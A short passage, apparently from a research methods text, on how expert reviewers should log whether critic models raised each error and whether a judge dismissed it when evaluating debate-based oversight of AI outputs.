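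For every error they find, the experts should record whether a critic raised it and whether any criterion covered it. If a critic raised the error but the judge dismissed it, the solution is a better judge or a better way of presenting evidence. Errors that no critic raised are more serious, because a more careful judge or another round of debate between the same models is unlikely to reveal them.
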